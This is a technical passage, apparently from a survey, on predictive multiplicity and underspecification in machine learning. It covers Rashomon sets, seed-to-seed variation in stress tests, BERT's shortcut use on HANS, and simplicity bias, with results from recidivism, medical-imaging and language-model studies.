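For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues calculate both measures with mixed-integer programs, optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. To find the discrepancy, the program gives each example a variable that is 1 if the candidate classifier agrees with the baseline and 0 otherwise. It then looks for the weights that minimise the number of agreements while keeping the error within the tolerance. To find the ambiguity, the program searches, for each example, for the most accurate classifier that contradicts the baseline on that example. The example is ambiguous if this classifier's error is within the tolerance. Because the search gives the lowest error at which a contradiction is possible, one run per example gives the ambiguity for every tolerance. If the solver runs out of time, it returns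 upper and lower limits.

"Predictive Multiplicity in Classification" (2020) reports this kind of disagreement for eight recidivism datasets from the United States. In the COMPAS data on rearrest for any crime, covering 5,380 people, the best linear classifier was wrong on 32.7 per cent of the training examples. One competing classifier that was one percentage point less accurate changed 17 per cent of the predictions. For 44 per cent of the people, the prediction depended on which classifier within that tolerance the developer chose. Across the eight datasets, this share ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, the share was 72.9 per cent among African-Americans and 37.2 per cent among white people.

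A discrepancy of 17 per cent is far below the 66 per cent that the inequality allows, but much higher than the 7 per cent the researchers found when they trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties instead of solving the programs. Ambiguity in that pool was 10 per cent. They conclude that such a pool can reveal multiplicity but cannot prove that there is none.

Singh and Castillo (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They found many similarly accurate models, which agreed on individuals substantially more often than the worst case would allow. They studied RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, with data on 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. Their outcome was a return to prison within five years to serve a new sentence, not just a rearrest. They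 searched for simple scoring systems with whole-number weights, constrained so that progress in rehabilitation could only lower a person's risk score.

For a pool of models with average error r, pairwise disagreement is greatest when the mistakes are spread evenly, so that a share r of the models is wrong about each person. Two random models then disagree with probability 2r(1 − r), which is 44 per cent if r is one third. The four classifiers in the table reach this maximum, since 2 × ¼ × ¾ is the 37.5 per cent found earlier. Real models tend to be wrong about the same people, which lowers disagreement without making the predictions for those people more accurate.

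The two studies are compatible because Marx and colleagues searched all linear classifiers within the tolerance for the one that disagreed most, while Singh and Castillo examined a finite set of models from a more constrained class. A prison service that would only consider scoring systems from that class has less reason to worry about the other classifiers. For the remaining disagreements, Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. On the toy pictures, the corresponding policy predicts 1 only if all four rules do, which is the same as the "both" rule. This policy resolves disagreements by treating one kind of error as worse, and it adds no evidence about which models are right.

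### The same answer from different features

Singh and Castillo also tested whether models with different weights give different predictions, and found that large differences in structure need not produce much multiplicity. In the 2020 COMPAS results, the program found a classifier that contradicted the baseline on one particular person but had the same training error (32.7 per cent) and test error (33.4 per cent). The two classifiers gave almost everyone else the same prediction, yet their weights differed widely. The weight on being 25 or younger is 0.5 in one and 10.3 in the other, and the weight on being female is −16.3 in one and −9.7 in the other. Such differences can cancel out because many features overlap, so a change in one weight makes up for a change in another.

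When two models make the same prediction about a person for different reasons, the difference may not matter unless the person asks what to change. Suppose two equally good lending models both reject an applicant, one because of income and the other because of outstanding debt. The applicant would get different advice depending on which model was used, and comparing only the predictions would not show this.

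Agreement of this kind is also weak evidence that the models will agree on shifted data. A developer can expose a difference like the one between the shape and background rules by changing one feature at a time. If a picture has both bits set to 1, replacing the background so that its bit becomes 0 raises the conflict ratio from 0 to 0.5. This is harder with photographs, because someone has to know that the background is worth changing and change it without altering anything else.

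### Perturbed weights and dropout

For large neural networks, researchers can only sample the Rashomon set, usually by retraining with different seeds. Any measure of disagreement from this sample is a lower bound for the full set, because networks outside the sample might disagree more.

Hsu and Calmon instead search for disagreement on purpose. They start from one trained network, pick an input and a class, and gradually adjust the weights to raise the network's score for that class. They stop when the test loss has risen by more than the tolerance, then repeat this for each class. On data about income, recidivism, school mathematics and small photographs, this method, called adversarial weight perturbation, found a higher Rashomon Capacity than pools of networks trained from different starting weights. It requires a separate search for every input and class.

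They also tried two alternatives that didn't work. In one, they retrained the network with a wrong label on the chosen example, but a single wrong label usually had little effect on the network. In the other, they moved every weight by a small fixed step in the direction that raised the score, but this increased the loss so quickly that most of the new networks fell outside the Rashomon set.

Random perturbation takes much less computation. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* takes one trained network and randomly removes some of its weights, or multiplies each by a random number close to 1. Each draw gives a new network without further training, and networks within the tolerance are added to the sample. For ridge regression with uncorrelated, standardised inputs, the paper proves that a perturbed model stays in the Rashomon set with probability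 at least 1 − (1 + λ)pM/ε, where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights, p is the share of weights removed and M is an upper limit on the sum of the squared weights. With λ = 0, M = 1, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the probability is at least 90 per cent.

On six financial and medical datasets, dropout mostly found more disagreement than retraining did at the same tolerance, and it was 29 to 306 times as fast per model. Adversarial perturbation found the most disagreement but took more than 1,000 times as long as dropout. According to the paper, dropout on very large networks may find only models close to the original and do worse than retraining. The suggested remedy is to train a few networks separately and apply dropout to each.

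The toy problem shows why a search near one model can miss others that fit equally well. The search starts from the linear model with weight 1 on shape and 0 on background. Dropout multiplies the weights, so the background weight stays at 0 and the search never reaches the model with weight 1 on background. Adversarial perturbation raises the background weight but leaves the shape weight at 1, because that is the quickest way to raise the score of a picture with shape 0 and background 1. When the background weight reaches t, the average squared error on the 100 pictures has risen by t²/2. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search stops at t = 0.14 and gives that picture a score of 0.14. The model that uses only background fits all the training pictures and gives it a score of 1. To reach that model, the search would have to lower the shape weight while raising the background weight.

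### Local ensembles

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) scores an input by how much the prediction would vary if the weights changed together, but only in directions that barely affect the training loss.

1. Train one network until its loss is close to a minimum.
2. Describe how the loss curves around that point. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, contains this information. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and the eigenvalue of each one measures how steeply the loss curves in that direction.
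3. Find the m directions with the largest eigenvalues. The remaining directions are nearly flat, so moving the weights along them gives other models that fit about equally well.
4. For a new input x, calculate the gradient g of the prediction, which shows how the prediction responds to a small change in each weight.
5. Subtract the parts of g that point along the m steep directions. The length of what remains is the score.

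If U is the matrix whose columns are the flat directions and g is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, the score is ‖Uᵀg‖. To a first approximation, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the prediction when the weights move randomly along the flat directions. This is because a random move Δ with variance s² in each flat direction changes the prediction by about gᵀΔ, and the variance of that change is s²‖Uᵀg‖².

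For a linear model of the toy problem, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights is the input. As in the ridge ellipse, the loss is steep when both weights rise together and flat, with an eigenvalue of 0, when one rises as the other falls. The input (1, 1) points entirely in the steep direction, so its score is 0. The input (1, 0) lies halfway between the two directions, so its score is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The method detects that evidence is missing using one trained model and no labels for the new pictures. Older methods that divide by the eigenvalues fail here because they would divide by zero.

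The score depends on m, the number of top Hessian eigenvectors treated as steep directions. If m is too small, some steep directions are counted as flat and the score exaggerates the uncertainty. If m is too large, the score misses some directions that the data leave unconstrained. Computing all the Hessian's eigenvectors is infeasible for a large network, so Madras and colleagues estimate the top ones with the Lanczos iteration, which doesn't require writing out the whole Hessian.

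They first compared the scores with the spread of predictions across 20 networks trained with different seeds. The correlations on four tabular datasets were 0.87, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.50. In another experiment, they added features that were mixtures of two existing features in the training data but not in half the test data. The method detected the altered inputs better than three baselines that measured distance to the nearest training example. It also chose more useful images to label than random selection did when they trained classifiers of digits and clothing from only 20 labelled images.

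In the test closest to the toy problem, networks learned to predict one attribute of celebrities in photographs, "male" or "attractive". They were trained only on photographs in which that attribute matched a second one, wearing glasses or a hat. In the test set, the attributes conflicted in half the photographs. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a random conflicting photograph gets a higher score than a random matching one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. One version of the method uses the gradient of the prediction. The other uses the gradient of the loss, for whichever possible label gives the lower score. A simple baseline treats low confidence as a warning.

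| Label and matched attribute | Error, matching photos | Error, conflicting photos | AUC, loss version | AUC, prediction version | AUC, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, glasses | 3% | 98% | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Male, hat | 6% | 96% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Attractive, glasses | 1% | 90% | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Attractive, hat | 2% | 93% | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

The networks had almost entirely learned the glasses or the hat. The loss version detected the conflicts moderately well for "male", but hardly better than low confidence did. For "attractive", it did slightly worse than chance, and the prediction version reached 0.58 at most. A deferral system using these scores would have missed many of the errors.

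Madras and colleagues suspect the failures are related to the curvature of the loss, since some of the networks were probably not close enough to a minimum. They also say the method can't replace a full ensemble, which may contain quite different solutions. In the toy problem, the loss is flat along a straight line from the shape model to the background model, so a local method can detect both. In a real network, a model that recognises faces by the intended features may lie far from one that recognises glasses, with no flat direction leading from one to the other.

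### Noise and missing evidence

Good models can disagree because the labels are noisy or because the data never covered the case. Measures based on yes-or-no answers do not separate these causes. Suppose the toy developer adds 20 pictures with shape 1 and background 0 in which the object is blurred, and the labellers mark ten as 1 and ten as 0. Each of the four rules now makes ten mistakes, and they still divide two against two on such pictures. The conflict ratio is 0.5, as it was when the training set had no such pictures.

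Scores do separate the two cases. Suppose a model can assign any score from 0 to 1 to each of the four possible pictures, and the tolerance is 0.01 in average squared error. In the original problem, near-optimal models can give the picture with shape 1 and background 0 any score at all. With the 20 blurred pictures, their scores must lie between about 0.26 and 0.74, and with 200 between 0.38 and 0.62. More blurred pictures would bring the models to agree that the probability is one half, but in the original problem even a million more pictures with matching bits would leave the range at 0 to 1. Hsu and Calmon similarly note that a score of 50 per cent is not itself a sign of multiplicity, since every good model may give the same 50 per cent.

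The distinction affects how much it helps to defer to a person. If the label is noisy, a person who sees the same blurred picture may do no better than the models, although a second photograph might help. If evidence is missing, a person who knows that shape matters can settle the case.

The study by Frohnapfel and colleagues is mostly about noise. They interpret the European Union's AI Act to mean that providers of high-risk systems should report performance for specific persons as well as overall. They recommend that providers give the organisations using such a system a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each person assessed. An amending law postponed the provisions for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review* in July 2026.

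One experiment on how to build a good pool of models used synthetic data in which half of the points lie in a region where the labels are pure chance. The correct conflict ratio is 0.5 in that region and 0 elsewhere. 10,000 decision trees trained on the same 8,000 points, with only the settings and the seed changed, made similar predictions even in the random region, so the pool greatly underestimated the conflict. A pool of only 200 trees, each trained on 800 points drawn at random from the same data, gave an estimate close to the correct ratio. The same researchers' experiment with American employment data, using 253 trees per pool, gave a similar result. Resampling the data or adding a little noise to the features produced about as many conflicts as training each tree on entirely new data.

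Both experiments used a tolerance of ten percentage points. On the employment data, this admits trees with 67.6 per cent accuracy when the best has 77.6 per cent, so some of the conflict comes from plainly worse models. The ranking of methods also depends on the kind of conflict being measured. Hiding a random feature from each tree was one of the weaker methods on the employment data, but it would be the best on the toy pictures. Resampling the 100 pictures never produces a conflict input, so a learner that prefers backgrounds returns the background rule every time. If the developer hides one of the two features from each tree, about half of the trees must use the shape, and they contradict the others on every conflict input.

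## Stress tests across random seeds

The way a developer builds a pool of models determines which disagreements can appear in it. D'Amour and colleagues built theirs by retraining the same system with different random seeds, a method that works for almost any kind of model. Disagreements among these models show which behaviours the training procedure leaves undetermined, and a system could also use them to decide when to abstain.

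### The protocol and its checks

1. Train the system several times and change only the seed, or another choice that should not matter.
2. Confirm that all the models score about the same on ordinary test data, so that they count as near-optimal.
3. Run every model on one or more stress tests, each of which probes one required behaviour.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test results with the spread on ordinary test data.

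The stress tests come in three types. A stratified evaluation splits ordinary test data by some feature, such as a patient's skin type, and compares accuracy across the groups. A shifted evaluation measures average accuracy on data from another distribution, such as photographs with simulated snow. A contrastive evaluation changes one thing in a single input and checks whether the output responds as it should.

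A stratified evaluation can't distinguish the four toy rules. If the developer splits the ordinary test pictures by background, every rule scores 100 per cent in both groups, because neither group contains a conflict input. On a shifted test set with 50 conflict inputs of each kind, the shape rule scores 100 per cent, the background rule 0, and the "both" and "either" rules 50 each. A contrastive evaluation also distinguishes "both" from "either". Changing the background of a picture with shape 1 and background 1 changes the output of "both" but not of "either", while changing the background of a picture with shape 0 and background 0 changes the output of "either" but not of "both". Only the shape rule gives the same output before and after every change. The developer doesn't need labels for the altered pictures, but must know that the background should not matter.

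D'Amour and colleagues check three properties of a spread in stress-test results before treating it as evidence of underspecification. First, they compare its size with the spread on ordinary test data, or with a yardstick such as the gap between different types of model. Second, they check whether ordinary accuracy predicts the stress-test result, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A high correlation would suggest that the tolerance was too generous and that the developer could keep the most accurate model. Third, they check whether the models differ systematically, since some may have scored better by chance.

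In the toy problem, suppose that training returns each of the four rules equally often. The models' scores on the 100 conflict inputs then average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. Models that guessed at random on every picture would have the same average, but a standard deviation of only 5 points. The larger spread therefore means that the runs learned different rules.

### Epidemics, genetic scores and random features

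The simplest example in the paper has only two unknowns. In a standard model of an epidemic, each of N people is susceptible, infected or recovered, and the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D,

where S is the number of susceptible people, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the rate is (β − 1/D)I. The early case counts therefore determine the growth rate β − 1/D, but neither β nor D.

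D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this model, so the model class contained the true model, and they fitted β and D to the early part of the outbreak. Different initial guesses for D led to fits that matched the early data equally well but predicted peaks that could differ by orders of magnitude. For example, the early growth rate is 0.3 per day both when β = 1.3 and D = 1 and when β = 0.35 and D = 20. The largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD), which is about 3 per cent in the first case and 58 per cent in the second.

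The distribution of forecasts also depended on the distribution from which the researchers drew the initial guess. If most runs predict a small peak, that may only reflect their starting points. Epidemiologists narrow the range of forecasts with outside evidence, such as data on how long patients remain infectious and how many contacts people have.

A second example, with real data, involves polygenic risk scores, which predict a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Some variants occur together so often that the data hardly show which of them matters, so a common method groups them into clusters and keeps one variant from each. D'Amour and colleagues used the UK Biobank, a British health database, to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, picking different variants from the clusters each time. All the scores did about equally well on the British training population.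 Their performance varied far more on people the study classed as "non-British", and the rank correlation between performance on the two populations was only 0.135. The variants selected by a widely used tool did slightly better than random picks on the British data, but no better on the other group.

The paper also analyses a network whose first-layer weights stay random while only the second layer is trained. In the limit of many neurons and many data points, two such networks with different random weights have the same error on ordinary data. Yet an adversary who knows one network's weights can add the same small shift to every input and roughly triple that network's error while hardly affecting the other's. Each network is vulnerable to a different shift, so choosing one that performed well under a particular shift does not protect a developer against others.

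### Photographs, medical images and patient records

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The copies differed only in their seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, by continuing its training on ImageNet in 30 separate runs. The stress tests were ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, and artificially corrupted versions of the ImageNet test pictures. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

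| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.11) | 86.2 (0.09) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict accuracy on any of the corrupted sets. It predicted accuracy on ObjectNet somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT. The researchers also calculated how much the runs would vary if errors fell on them at random. The actual variation was about that large on ordinary images but clearly larger on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 for ResNet-50 and lower for BiT), so some runs were really better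 than others on ObjectNet.

However, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the ResNet-50 models' accuracy by 56 points on average, and most of that drop occurred in every run. Under the protocol, only the variation between runs counts as underspecification. The shared drop could come from structural conflict or from an inductive bias that all the runs share.

The medical-imaging evidence is weaker, partly because each pool had only ten models. One system detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models' performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007 in a test that allows for the smaller number of images, 287 against 3,712). Two of the models estimated risk almost equally well for the four familiar camera types but differed markedly for the new one.

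The other system classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more between runs on some skin types than it did overall, but chance could explain the variation for three of the four types tested. The exception was type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, with a p-value of 0.03. Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11 per cent of the time, and the researchers call the result exploratory.

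The health-record study used records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose this from blood tests, which staff usually take in the morning, with extra tests for patients they are worried about. A model can therefore learn from the time and type of the tests as well as from the patient's condition. The researchers trained 15 models, with five seeds for each of three kinds of network unit, and all of them scored similarly on ordinary test data. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

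In the stress tests, performance fell and varied more between models. Most of the decisions that flipped in one model did not flip in another that differed only in its seed. A model trained without the time of day predicted equally well on ordinary test data. This is good evidence that underspecification caused the models' reliance on the time of day, because removing the feature would have reduced accuracy if the cause were a structural conflict.

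### BERT and the HANS test

The largest spread appeared in a language task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained language model, BERT, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 had accuracies between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on ordinary test data, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the pairs on average.

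A model can do well on MNLI by answering "entails" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. The stress test HANS contains pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Word overlap is the spurious feature, and these pairs are the conflict inputs. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on them, and the shortcut scores 0. The table gives the accuracy of the 100 runs on the five kinds of pair that target word overlap.

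| First sentence | Second sentence, not entailed | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
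| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Across all five kinds together, the runs scored between 5 and 55 per cent, so none had fully learned the intended rule. The passive sentences in the last row show the limit of the method, because all 100 runs failed on them almost completely and the spread was close to zero.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many equally attractive minima of the loss, and that the initial weights and the order of examples decide which one a run reaches. Later work by Juneja and colleagues supports this. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), they found that the runs that generalise well and the runs that use the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss. A search that only varies the weights around one trained model would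 probably miss the other group.

D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment to pretraining, when a language model first learns from a large amount of general text. They pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. Performance on HANS and other stress tests varied with both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and the HANS score was only 0.07, but it reached about 0.4 for tests with spelling errors, so ordinary accuracy partly predicts some stress-test results.

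They also measured how much these models rely on gender stereotypes. In a task that scores how similar two sentences are, they compared the scores for "a doctor is walking" when paired with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". They correlated the difference with the actual share of women in each occupation. The correlation was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others, and it had little connection with accuracy on the task. A developer could therefore choose a less stereotyped model without losing accuracy.

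### Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in newer language models

Repeating these experiments on large models is expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons of fine-tuned models across several seeds are rare, and uses three seeds itself. For pretraining, the most complete public collection is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025). It contains 50 runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all tiny by current standards.

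Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was mostly stable across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs stood out, and both had jumps in loss during training that a developer would have noticed without a stress test. The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. If each question has four equally popular options, two models with that κ give the same answer to roughly 63 per cent of questions. Gender bias scores also varied a lot, but the researchers attribute this more to unreliable tests, such as those with few items, than to real differences between the models.

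Some evidence suggests that larger models trained with different seeds become more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models assign to the next word, or piece of a word. Early in training the models quickly converged, then diverged sharply. Later they slowly converged again, except for the smaller models, which never did. Larger models reconverged faster. Convergence was more reliable for frequent words and function words than for rare words and content words.

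Models that make similar predictions during pretraining can generalise differently after fine-tuning. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The training text made geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The stress test mixed cities from the two groups and counted answers within 10 degrees as correct.

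The final pretraining losses lay within a 5 per cent band, but stress-test scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 of the 278 runs reached 0.30. The tenth of the runs with the lowest pretraining loss included two of those 15, about as many as a random tenth would. Accuracy on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning did not identify them either, because many runs that scored high on those questions failed on the mixed questions. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the models with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered much less than the pretraining seed.

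They traced the difference to the models' internal representation of the cities. They trained two poor models to match the internal activations of a good one, and after fine-tuning, both improved to nearly 0.3 on the stress test. Training the poor models to copy the good model's next-word predictions instead made their predictions more like its own but did not help on the stress test. A version of the activation experiment also worked on Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. One 160-million-parameter model improved from 0.26 to 0.40 on a test of two-step questions. The main result comes from a small artificial world, and it is unknown whether the effect is as strong in today's large models.

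Seed studies of larger fine-tuned models show that some behaviours vary across seeds while others stay fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Its scores varied more across three seeds than they did after any change to the data or training recipe, but in all three runs the model reasoned entirely in Greek and at a similar length. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned each model five times and measured how often it complied with harmful requests. The harmfulness score rose in every case, but its value could depend on the seed. In the most extreme case, one run scored 0.73 and another 0.82. The training procedure thus determined that the models would become less safe, but not exactly how much.

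### What repeated runs can establish

The Rashomon set contains at least as many distinct behaviours as any pool of near-optimal models drawn from it, even if the random seeds sample the set unevenly.

How many runs a developer needs depends on how rare the other behaviours are. Suppose again that training on the toy pictures returns the background rule in 90 per cent of runs and the shape rule in 10 per cent. There is a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten runs will all return the background rule, and a developer needs 29 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the shape rule. About 5.4 per cent of Yang and Park's models generalised well, so a study with ten seeds would have missed all such models 57 per cent of the time. More seeds will not reveal a rule that the procedure never returns. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture that also varying the optimiser, the batch size and the way of drawing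 initial weights would reveal a far larger set of near-optimal models.

The most common behaviour in a pool may not be the right one, as the toy example shows. A stress test can help a developer choose a run, but only for the behaviour it covers. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 fine-tuned BERT models, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated. The model that handles misspelled words best may not do best on HANS, so a developer who uses one test to choose a run still has to check the others.

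### Ordinary noise and lucky seeds

Some of the variation between runs is luck on a finite test set rather than a difference in the rules the models learned. To investigate this, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 for each of several training lengths. After the longest training, accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points.

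Jordan split the test set in half to check whether the seeds with the highest scores were really better. The top quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. With ordinary test data and full training, picking the best seed therefore just fits the seed to the test set.

Jordan also gives a formula for separating noise from real differences. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get test example i wrong. If errors on different examples are independent, the variance of the error rate between runs on a test set of n examples is

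(1/n²) × Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Any variance above the formula's value, multiplied by n/(n − 1), estimates how much the runs would differ on an unlimited supply of new examples. For the toy conflict inputs, each picture is misclassified in half the runs, so the formula gives a variance of 0.25/100, or a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as for random guessing. The observed standard deviation was 35 points, so almost all of it reflects real differences between runs. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.15 points, but the real one was only about 0.03.

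This result does not contradict D'Amour and colleagues, because their protocol requires near-equal performance on ordinary test data before the stress tests begin. The real differences between networks grew when Jordan changed the test distribution. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary test set and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted set. Jordan does not know why the variance rises with the shift, but different learned features would be one explanation. On HANS, noise is much too small to explain the spread. Even with only 100 sentence pairs, independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most 5 points, but the observed standard deviation was 17 points on the pairs that swap subject and object.

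A seed's advantage on validation data can also carry over to ordinary test data when training is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same. For the smaller version, the real standard deviation between runs was about 0.2 points, and choosing a seed by its validation score was nearly useless. For the larger version, it was about 2.1 points, so a developer who trains it several times and keeps the best run gets a better model.

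Claims that one method beats another need to account for both test-set noise and real variation between training runs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) collects run-to-run standard deviations from medical imaging studies, which range from 0.002 to 0.024 on scales from 0 to 1, and uses 0.01 in a simulation. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, even on an unlimited test set. A method that is one point ahead then has roughly a 24 per cent chance of being no better on average. The chance is higher with finite test sets, and the simulation suggests that classifiers tested on fewer than 300 patients can differ by as much as six points without good evidence that one is really better.

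These figures may be too pessimistic for larger studies, as Sanchez and colleagues accept. The test sets had only 16 to 188 cases, so some of the variation between seeds is probably the kind of noise that Jordan describes, which shrinks as the test set grows. But Sanchez and colleagues expect that variation within subgroups, such as patients of one age or from one hospital, may remain substantial even in large test sets.

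## When the near-optimal models agree on the wrong feature

All 100 BERT runs failed almost completely on the passive sentences in HANS because they nearly always answered "entails". A system that passes inputs to a person only when its models disagree would have answered most of these sentences itself and gotten them wrong. Models can agree on a wrong answer because the right rule makes too many errors on the training data to be in the Rashomon set (a structural conflict), or because the right rule is in the set but training never reaches it (a narrow search).

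### Structural conflict in the toy problem

Suppose the developer replaces four of the 100 toy pictures with conflict inputs, two with shape 1 and background 0 and two with shape 0 and background 1. A hurried labeller judges these four by background. The middle column of the table gives each rule's errors under these labels, and the last column gives its errors if the labeller had judged the four by shape. The other twelve rules each get at least 48 pictures wrong in either case.

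| Rule | Training error if the four labels follow the background | Training error if they follow the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 0% | 4% |
| Both | 2% | 2% |
| Either | 2% | 2% |
| Shape | 4% | 0% |

If the labels follow the background and ε is 1 per cent, the Rashomon set contains only the background rule. With only one rule there is no disagreement, so the system never defers. If 20 of the next 100 pictures are conflict inputs, it answers all 100 and gets those 20 wrong. With the original training set, it would have deferred on those 20.

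At ε = 2 per cent, "both" and "either" join the set, and the three rules split two to one on every conflict input. A system that defers on any disagreement would pass all 20 pictures to a person. A majority vote would get all 20 wrong, because only one of the three rules is right on each picture. The shape rule enters the set at 4 per cent.

The tolerance needed to see any disagreement depends on how common the misleading pictures are. If a share q of the training pictures are conflict inputs labelled by background, half of each kind, then "both" and "either" have an error of q/2 and the shape rule has an error of q, so disagreement starts at ε = q/2. A developer who doesn't know which labels are misleading doesn't know q. More data of the same kind would not help. The errors would stay at 0 per cent for the background rule, 2 per cent for "both" and "either", and 4 per cent for the shape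 rule, and the background rule's lead would become more certain.

Suppose instead that the four labels follow the shape. At ε = 1 per cent only the shape rule is left, and it is right on every picture. The two training sets are identical except that the two bits have swapped names, so any calculation that treats the bits alike gives the same result for both. In each case the Rashomon ratio is 1/16 and every measure of disagreement is at its minimum. An observer can tell whether the remaining rule is the right one only by knowing which bit should decide the label.

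### Narrow search and simplicity bias

In the original toy problem, the shape rule is in the set, but training may never return it if backgrounds are easier to learn. Trained neural networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore others, which is called simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. They generated examples with 50 features, each of which perfectly predicts the label on its own. For one feature, a single cut separates the two classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts.

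To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of the features among the test examples, which breaks their link with the label. Shuffling the simple, one-cut feature reduced the AUC to 0.5, which is chance, while shuffling all the others left it at a perfect 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. In further tests, it held for three optimisers combined with four activation functions, and when there were 249 complex features and only one simple one. When the researchers removed the simple feature, the same kind of network reached 100 per cent accuracy with the others. The networks could therefore learn rules based on the complex features, but training did not find those rules while the simple feature was present.

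The result was similar for pictures made by stacking a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, on top of a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image classifiers with different architectures all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, so combining them would not have produced any disagreement. Shuffling the vehicles did not noticeably change the networks' scores, so a system that defers when a model has low confidence would also have missed the contradiction between the digit and the vehicle.

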